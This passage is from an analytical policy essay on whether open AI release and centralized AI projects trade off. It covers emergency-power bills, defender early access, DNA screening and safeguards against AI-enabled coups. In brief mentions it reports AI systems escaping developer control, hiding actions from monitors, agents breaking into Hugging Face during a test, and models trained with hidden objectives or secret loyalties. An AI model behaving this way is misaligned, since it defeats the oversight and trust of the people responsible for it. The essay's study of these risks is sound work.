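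The public record might suggest a low *t* if only stolen weights count as escapes, but *t* should be higher if open copies count too. The period also matters. In Commey's main example, which also uses invented numbers, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of getting an adequate substitute within one year and 85% within two.

The other three numbers are guesses, because there has been no AI misuse disaster or merged project to calculate them from. Even experts have to rely on judgement for *e*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one participant illustrated the danger of centralized power by imagining three corporations selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

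Better records could narrow some of these guesses. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who could not act without a public release. Measuring the first would help most in estimating *t*. If *r* is 0.4 and the other numbers are as in the table, the choice depends on whether *t* is above or below 0.30, and the existing evidence is compatible with either.

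## Whether openness and centralization are real alternatives

The invented cases that joined the two paths mostly left a trade-off in place. So the claim that each danger can cause the other (call it the *coupling thesis*) does not abolish the choice between them. How much it changes depends on what people mean when they call openness and centralization alternatives. They may mean any of three things:

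1. Only one of the two bad outcomes, a misuse disaster or lasting control, can happen.
2. A government can choose only one of the two policies.
3. Any step that reduces one of the risks increases the other.

### Both bad outcomes can happen

People assume that the world must end up with either disaster or tyranny when they treat open models as a complete protection against tyranny, or a central project as a complete protection against misuse. Hardly anyone states this assumption outright. It is wrong if open models could lead to tyranny or a central project could lead to misuse, even if neither is likely.

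Boaz Barak gives an example in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* People blame AI for large job losses, and then a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of all new models, partly because it wants the computing power for itself, so only the developers and the national security agencies can use the best models. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. This is path one followed by the beginning of path two, though it ends in war instead of theft. Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a combination of events like these rather than a single event.

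The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) develops the idea more systematically in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A *polycrisis* is a set of harms that make one another worse. In Bales's model, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, the spread of biological weapons and the concentration of wealth and power, which together do much more damage than they would separately. The total damage is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which either extinction or a permanent dictatorship could do.

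Most of his case for the interaction concerns society's ability to respond. A biological attack would take up money, officials' time and hospital beds, as COVID-19 did in Britain, leaving less for other problems. Disinformation would make it harder to agree on what to do, and rich people who were unharmed would have little reason to act. Institutions that might have stopped a small group from accumulating power would then work less well.

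In path one, by contrast, a disaster makes the state stronger. Bales allows for both possibilities. In a footnote, he suggests that AI might first weaken a state, which might let authoritarians stage a coup and then build a much more powerful state.

Bales accepts that harms can offset one another, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he deliberately sets such cases aside to look at ones that go badly. His model is therefore good evidence that one world could suffer both outcomes, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

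Widely available AI could also lead to heavy control without any government taking emergency powers. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes liberal democracy as a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy. Hammond expects slow governments to lose ground as AI spreads, and private organizations to take over protecting people from its misuse. Airports already work a little like this, with face scanners and searches that travellers accept as a condition of entry. In his timeline, neighbourhoods run their own drones and facial recognition by the late 2030s, and infrastructure companies later decide which AI systems may operate. Countries end up as police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies whose governments use AI well, and strong states conquer their failed neighbours.

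In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) call the two ways out of the corridor a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan". Hammond's private cities would not quite amount to lasting control, because many landlords and companies would share the power, although the two might feel the same to a resident who could not afford to leave.

Hammond assumed that the American government would respond slowly. In 2026, it forced two models offline about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. But ordering one company to switch off a model takes far less capacity than policing everyone who uses AI, so this is only partial evidence against his assumption.

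### Policies between the extremes

Openness and centralization each combine several decisions: how many groups develop the best models, whether they publish the weights, who else may use the models, and who supervises them. A government can make these decisions separately. Forethought points out that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. A government could also keep several developers and regulate the race between them. Forethought recommends improving both arrangements rather than pushing to merge the developers into one project.

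Publishing weights does not distribute AI evenly either. *All Watched Over* (2026), on Barak's blog Windows on Theory, notes that AI systems are getting bigger and running in ever larger data centres, whereas computers became smaller and more widely available from the 1970s. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own machines that can run it. Even with open weights, a few owners could therefore still hold the computing power.

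In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the AI researchers Asawa and Gonzalez call the choice in their title a false dichotomy. They want independent institutions that study the most advanced models and share what they learn, without necessarily releasing weights. Patents are a precedent for something between secrecy and full release, since an inventor gets temporary protection in return for explaining how the invention works. Asawa and Gonzalez don't specify how the institutions should be designed. They also concede that open models weak enough to be safe would do little to spread power, so some trade-off between safety and spreading power remains.

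Barak accepts some restrictions for safety but wants them "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He is wary of any measure that reduces competition between developers or reserves the best models for a chosen few.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory tests of roughly this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. Outsiders would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on one of these four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

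Those limits connect misuse with tyranny, because they are meant to stop power over dangerous models from becoming a political weapon. But they address the abuse of a regulation adopted in advance, while path one concerns a government's reaction to a disaster. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists misuse by small groups and AI-enabled totalitarianism as separate risks. He may still believe that one could cause the other, but the list does not explain how.

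Policies between openness and centralization would exist even if the coupling thesis were false. But if the thesis is true, a government may not be able to keep the policy it chooses. It may allow open models and then ban them after an attack, or start a single closed project and then find that foreign developers have published something similar. It is therefore more useful to compare what the policies are likely to turn into than to compare them as first adopted.

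Some options still exclude each other, since a particular model's weights are either public or not. A developer that withholds weights can publish them later, but nobody can undo their publication. This is a reason to wait when a model's dangers are unclear. It is a weaker reason to merge developers, because a merged project with powerful allies in government might also be very hard to break up.

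### What is left of the trade-off

Suppose a government requires developers to keep models with advanced hacking ability closed. Fewer people can misuse the models, but the companies and officials who control access gain power, which makes lasting control more likely. The rule also has an opposing effect, because fewer attacks mean fewer emergencies in which they could take more power. If this second effect is larger than the first, the rule reduces both the risk of misuse and the risk of lasting control. If it is smaller, the rule reduces misuse at the expense of making lasting control more likely. The coupling thesis is a reason to count the second effect, but it does not show that this effect is usually larger.

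The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that the trade-off could be very steep. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, quotes his *vulnerable world hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semianarchic default condition". In that condition, people have a wide range of motives, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no global authority can reliably stop states from endangering one another.

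Bostrom finds it plausible that if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city, more than one person in a million would want to use it, whatever the punishment. That is more than 8,000 people worldwide, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. If it cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

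Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other reasons, including the danger that a despot takes over the machinery. He does not conclude that anyone should build it. He also argues, in a way that resembles path one, that a well-intentioned surveillance system started in a calm period might prevent a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. This could be true, but it depends on lasting safeguards, because the earlier system also gives a future despot equipment that might otherwise never have existed.

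No one knows whether AI will make destruction that easy. If it doesn't, a society that accepted such surveillance would have risked tyranny for little benefit. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin worries that officials may gradually extend even necessary surveillance to other purposes.

Ćirković proposes that control could also lead back to disaster, because totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would want to destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, harsh surveillance would catch more plotters but also create more of them. However, a novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and a regime that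 watched everyone might stop the extra plotters too.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organization fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting models could make both dangers worse. Someone with a full model can do more than someone with supervised access to it, so if AI becomes very powerful, anyone who wants power or money will try to get the full model. Rich companies and governments can train their own, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. Others can get the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft, and pass them on. Large companies, governments and organized criminals would then have the best AI, while ordinary people who obey the rules would have only the supervised version. He adds that a struggle for access could itself set off the misuse that the restrictions were supposed to prevent.

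Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, similarly fears "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or adapt. Howard proposes instead to leave model development unrestricted, regulate dangerous uses, hold people liable for the harm they do, and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

Howard was right that open copies would follow closed models quickly, but he was too relaxed about the danger. "We have time," he wrote, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Three years later, open models could carry out complex cyberattacks. Liability also does little to deter attackers who expect to die or remain anonymous. Howard trusts the much larger number of well-meaning people to use the same models for defence, which may work better in some fields than others.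 Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but is less sure about biological weapons. If so, restricting a model's hacking ability might add little safety relative to the power it concentrates, while restricting its knowledge of viruses might add much more.

A central project could be dangerous even if it never leaked. Some of its opponents compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who mean to use it well. They argue that people behave decently partly because they depend on others, and that a project strong enough to take over the world would no longer depend on anyone. It would also attract people who wanted that power. Several projects could restrain one another, unless they colluded.

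Forethought's guess that a merger would do more harm than good rests on the same worry. A merged project would have less reason to sell access to its best models, no Western competitors able to expose its misconduct, and closer ties to the government. Congress could require it to sell access and submit to outside checks. But the project could stop complying once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive. Forethought is very unsure about its conclusion, though it thinks nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good.

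### Objections to the coupling thesis

**The paths have too many uncertain steps.** If each of the five steps in path two has a 50% chance of following the previous one, the path leads to misuse only about 3% of the time. Bales answers this kind of objection by comparing his work to planning a NASA mission, where engineers examine failures that are plausible enough to prepare for without proving that any will occur. This comparison justifies studying the paths, but it would not justify an expensive policy.

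A better reply is that people in the debate already accept many of the steps. Someone who fears a misuse disaster from open models accepts the first two steps of path one. The thesis adds that a government would take emergency powers and that those powers would last, and both have happened many times after other disasters. On path two, a capability can escape in several ways. If theft, leaks, distillation and replication each had an independent 20% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 59%. The objection is still strong against the end of path two, since a state that stole a model would have good reasons not to share it.

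**The paths differ in strength and speed.** Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of 9/11, while the first open model that Z.ai presented as a challenge to Mythos took more than four months. Emergency powers can last for decades, but a lead in AI may last only months. Martin rates totalitarianism as less plausible but more severe than "decay", a category that includes the spread of dangerous weapons. He says his ratings are first impressions, and his categories do not match the two paths exactly.

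The thesis can hold even if the paths are not equal. Because they differ, supporters of a central project cannot count on keeping its capabilities exclusive for long, and a disaster may not leave supporters of openness time for a long public debate.

**Either camp can use the link between proliferation disasters and centralization against the other.** Opponents of open models can say that releasing them will lead to a police state, while opponents of restrictions can say that closed models will leak to criminals anyway. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects a small disaster to bring a ban, so he thinks campaigners should not waste political influence on seeking a ban now. People who agree about the link could therefore still disagree about whether to ban open models, release them or wait.

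A claim can be true even if people use it selectively, and the selective uses are fairly easy to spot. Someone who wants to restrict models now to avoid a crackdown later is proposing some control for a chance of avoiding more. That makes sense only if the early rules are milder, or easier to check and repeal, than the emergency ones would be. Someone who opposes restrictions because models leak has to explain why a leak to a few groups would be worse than a release to everybody. Howard answers that a leak arms criminals while leaving the public without the same tools, but that holds only if the public can use those tools to defend itself.

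Commercial interests give people more reason to use these arguments selectively. Asawa and Gonzalez note that the companies that know the most about dangerous capabilities could also gain from rules that limit competition. Companies that sell chips or services to users of open models have an interest in arguing against such rules.

**A disaster may discredit the government.** Howard quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit on the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which turned many people against the country's one-party system and helped revive its civil society. But the ruling party kept the presidency until 2000. In China, protests and economic strain led the government to relax its COVID-19 controls in December 2022. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* reports that the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened. The government loosened its restrictions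 without giving up political power.

Whether a disaster weakens a government probably depends on whom people blame and what they can do about it. Officials could present themselves as the public's protectors if a terrorist used a foreign open-weight model, but they would be much more to blame if the model had leaked from the government's own central project, and voters might well remove them. Public blame is therefore more likely to stop a disaster from leading to further centralization when the disaster resulted from centralization than when it began with an open release. Even if voters removed the government, the next one would inherit its powers and, as in Hungary, might find some of them useful.

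## Measures that weaken both paths

Elections alone cannot be relied on to undo lasting control. A better remedy would make one step of a path less likely without making another more likely. Few proposals fully do this, and some of the strongest protections against misuse or theft give officials more control over AI.

### Emergency powers written before the emergency

Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever plan is available, so its contents matter. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, some of the developer's employees are worried but do not know whom to contact in the government. The paper's ten recommendations include a hotline with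 trained staff, inspectors who work inside AI companies, regular drills, and written plans with triggers for starting emergency measures. None of the ten covers when the measures should stop. A plan could also include triggers for ending them, which would do more to prevent lasting control than triggers for starting them.

Guidelines from September 2025 apply China's general emergency system of prevention, monitoring, response and recovery to generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want developers to commit in advance to specific precautions if a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. This could prevent some disasters. But the guidelines also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of people's questions to AI models and the models' answers, and developers of many public models must show before release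 that the models uphold "core socialist values". A system that can detect requests for help with weapons can also detect political dissent, so preparing for a disaster can put the tools of lasting control in place before one happens.

Plans can also fail. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both had high death tolls from COVID-19. South Korea's revised disease law worked better, though the powers it grants are permanent.

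Two bills in the US House of Representatives would write emergency powers over AI into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day. The table compares the bills' emergency orders, using the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

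| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What justifies it | A present or impending risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as unintended behaviour that kills 10 people, or a system hiding its actions from a monitor |
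| When it ends | After 45 days if provisional or 90 if final; a final order is renewable on a fresh finding | No end date |
| Review in court | Yes, with a faster hearing before an official as another option | Yes, if the company asks within 60 days |
| Role of Congress | Receives each order, and reports twice a year | Receives a report on each order |

The FRONTIER Act has much better protections against lasting control. The secretary would have to explain each order, state what would end it, and lift it once the risk had passed. The June directive against Fable 5 might not have met the bill's standard, since Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known flaws. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could use the export law again by giving a different reason,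 such as the risk that a model would reach the wrong foreigners.

The Kill Switch Act requires large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, which would help with a closed model that got out of control but not with copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so people could dispute whether it covers the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in.

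Court review protects people only if somebody can bring a case and judges act quickly. Both bills let the company challenge an order, but neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act's summary mentions challenges by customers who lose access. The Kill Switch Act lets a company ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days.

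### Making an end date matter

The usual objection to fixed end dates is that officials renew powers routinely, as American presidents have done with the post-9/11 emergency. The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because the secretary who issued an order would also decide whether to renew it, and the summary mentions no limit on renewals. An order would need about 20 renewals to last five years. To use invented figures, if the chance of each renewal were 99%, the order would have an 82% chance of lasting that long, but if the chance of each were 90%, it would have only a 12% chance. Frequent deadlines therefore help a great deal if someone seriously reconsiders the order each time, but very little if renewal is nearly automatic.

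Congress could provide that reconsideration, but neither bill gives it a special power to cancel an order. A power that worked without the president's agreement would be hard to create. The 1976 law on national emergencies originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give itself this kind of power, so to end an emergency Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto.

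A better design would end an order automatically unless Congress voted to keep it. Legislators might still renew it by habit, as Hungary's did. To prevent this, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that the majority needed to keep emergency powers in force should rise over time, from a simple majority at first to 60% after two months, 70% after four, and 80% from then on. Viktor Orbán's majority of about two thirds would have been too small for the 70% vote, but it was large enough to change Hungary's constitution, so he could have abolished the rule.

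A strict rule like Ackerman's could also end a power that is still needed. A dangerous open-weight model stays in circulation, and a minority of legislators could block protections against it for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress could reduce this problem by passing ordinary laws for protections it expects to need permanently and keeping emergency orders for sudden threats.

### Disclosure, whistleblowers and the states

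None of these checks works if nobody knows about the order. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the Trump administration's secret framework for reviewing models (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Trahan has called the existing federal arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

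Her bill would require large developers to publish their safety policies, have outsiders audit them every year, and tell the government about serious incidents, including any theft of model weights. The incident reports would provide some of the missing evidence on whether a leading project attracts more thieves, though the public might not see them. The Kill Switch Act also requires incident reports but exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a security flaw could help the next attacker. There is less reason to hide that an order exists or how long it has lasted.

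The FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, contained. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this odd, because the bill sets up a confidential channel for reporting incidents. Without those protections, an employee who knew of a secret order or a concealed theft might not risk using the channel. Yet some secrets come out only through insiders, as when a leak exposed the NSA's collection of phone records.

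The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. This would simplify compliance but weaken a check on the federal government. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broader limits on state laws would make it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act's limits are narrower and don't affect generally applicable laws, so a state could probably still bring a case like California's against OpenAI.

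Neither bill has made much progress. Obernolte and Trahan's bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate talks on a separate bill had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Trump opposed new restrictions and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

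### Giving defenders a head start

*Tiered release* gives a developer options between keeping a model to itself and publishing the weights. The developer can let selected partners use the model, sell supervised access to everyone, or give the weights to approved researchers. The last option is probably the least secure, since Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights soon after sharing them with researchers.

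Project Glasswing is the best-known example of giving defenders early access. Its roughly 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but a contractor's access helped outsiders reach the model.

Early access also gives power to whoever chooses the partners. A bank that can use Mythos to search its software for flaws has an advantage over one that cannot, and officials who approve the list could reward their allies. Published criteria, a right to appeal and places for hospitals and small software projects would reduce this danger, but adding partners would also create more chances for leaks.

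Open developers can use the same method until they publish the weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners two weeks before publishing its weights, but defenders would probably need longer to find and repair the flaws in widely used software. Promising a publication date would stop temporary restrictions from becoming permanent, though keeping to that date could be reckless if testing revealed a serious danger.

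The method works better for hacking than for biology. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but nobody can make a population immune to a new virus that quickly. For biological knowledge, it makes more sense to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data and to restrict access to the later steps an attacker needs.

### Stopping weapons outside the model

One of those steps may be buying DNA, which many biologists order from companies that build it to specification. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, check the customer's identity, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. Screening can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from an open model, a stolen one or a textbook. It is also much less intrusive than monitoring everyone who uses AI, because it applies to relatively few companies.

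Screening still has large gaps. In a 2024 test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers improved it, the software caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work, though the study took place entirely on computers. Screening software also helps only if suppliers use it. The American rules of 2024 applied to buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. An attacker could also use a supplier in another country or a laboratory machine that makes DNA.

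Screening is one way to build *societal resilience*, a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had explained part of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters and web browsers can look for signs of fraud. They also argued that trying to keep AI in a few hands makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those few developers' security.

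Resilience is the most promising measure for both paths. Backups that let a hospital restore its systems in a day work equally well whether the attacker used a published model or a stolen one. They might also reduce the pressure for emergency powers, though five deaths from anthrax were enough to produce permanent regulation. Some forms of resilience carry their own risk of lasting control. Tracking everyone's contacts, for example, reveals far more about individuals than testing sewage for viruses does.

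The main objection is that resilience may come too slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. If organizations are slow to adopt AI, they will probably also be slow to strengthen their defences, as many have been to follow the NCSC's advice. Some attackers may adapt slowly too, but a single quick one can do a lot of damage. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by only months, while replacing a hospital's old equipment can take years. The case for resilience therefore supports starting to build defences now, but it doesn't justify publishing every model before those defences are ready.

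### Protecting several developers without merging them

As an alternative to a single AI project, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the US government help several developers protect their models. It could warn them about foreign hackers, test their defences, and set a minimum security standard. This would make theft harder without removing competition.

Strong security tends to centralize control. Protecting a model from criminals mostly takes good ordinary security, but protecting it from China's intelligence services may require background checks on staff, isolated computers, restrictions on foreign employees and the use of classified information. A government that grants security clearances can decide who works on advanced AI. It can also threaten to withdraw its help with security from a company that refuses some other request. Secrecy makes this control harder for outsiders to check,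 and employees under close surveillance are less likely to report wrongdoing.

The American defence industry provides some evidence that security does not require a merger. Roughly 10,000 legally separate companies are cleared to do classified work. But the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5, according to a 2022 Pentagon report on competition. Cuts in military spending after the Cold War were a major cause, so the decline is weak evidence that security rules reduce competition. It does suggest that private ownership does not guarantee a competitive industry when the government is the main customer.

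The government could limit the harm by publishing its security standard, paying part of smaller developers' costs, and giving people who lose a clearance an independent appeal. It could also keep the officials who advise on security out of decisions about releasing models. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety "out in the open", according to Roll Call, rather than inside the national security apparatus. Commerce would still need that apparatus to protect companies from the best foreign hackers. Some tension between security and independence would remain, and it would grow as developers tried to keep out stronger attackers.

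Even good security would not prevent others from replicating a capability. Slowing replication would take restrictions on chips or publications, which would further strengthen government control. Better security may therefore be more useful for giving defenders extra time than for trying to keep a capability exclusive forever.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, covers cases where the leaders of a project or a government take power without waiting for a disaster. It identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model before others began to rely on it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI good enough to plan a coup.

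It proposes that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and that outside experts test them for secret loyalties. Several groups would have access to the strongest capabilities, so nobody could use them alone. Governments would follow published rules on how they use AI, especially in the military. They would also buy AI from several developers, making it harder for one compromised model to take over all their systems.

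Nobody has tested these safeguards against a real attempt, but there is some evidence on audits. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one without access failed. Effective audits may therefore require giving more people access to the weights and data that a thief would want. Auditors could work on the developer's own computers to reduce the risk, but they would still be additional insiders.

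A leader with a model's weights could also retrain it to obey requests it was trained to refuse, so rules written into a model need to be combined with limits on who can retrain it alone. The rules would need exceptions for legitimate governments, because a model that refused every request involving force would be useless to an army defending a democracy.

Sharing a project among countries would give more governments a say. Forethought has studied Intelsat, an international satellite organization, as a precedent. The United States held about 61% of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964 and later accepted a limit of 40%. This shows that a leading country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But satellites for telephone calls posed little threat to anyone's survival. The stakes were closer to those of advanced AI in 1946, when the United States proposed international control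 of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working.

An international AI project could make its members less afraid of being shut out, which would give them less reason to steal. It would also depend on every member's vetting, as the Manhattan Project depended on Britain's when it accepted Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Countries outside the project might fear it more than they would fear several competing companies. And if its members agreed to abuse their power, there might be nobody else able to stop them.

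### Which links each measure affects

The table compares each measure with doing nothing new. The entries give the likely direction of the effect, which may be small. "Little" means little direct effect.

| Measure | Openness leading to disaster | Disaster leading to lasting control | Central project leading directly to lasting control | Escape from a central project, then misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
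| Crisis plans and drills | Help | Unknown | Unknown | Help |
| End dates that officials can renew alone | Little | Unknown | Little | Little |
| End dates that only a vote in Congress can extend | Little | Help | Little | Little |
| Public orders and protected whistleblowers | Little | Help | Help | Unknown |
| Independent court review | Little | Help | Help | Little |
| Early access for defenders | Help | Unknown | Harm | Unknown |
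| DNA synthesis screening | Help | Little | Little | Help |
| Broader societal resilience | Help | Unknown | Little | Help |
| Government security for several developers | Little | Unknown | Harm | Help |
| Rules and audits against AI-enabled coups | Little | Help | Help | Unknown |
| A shared international project | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
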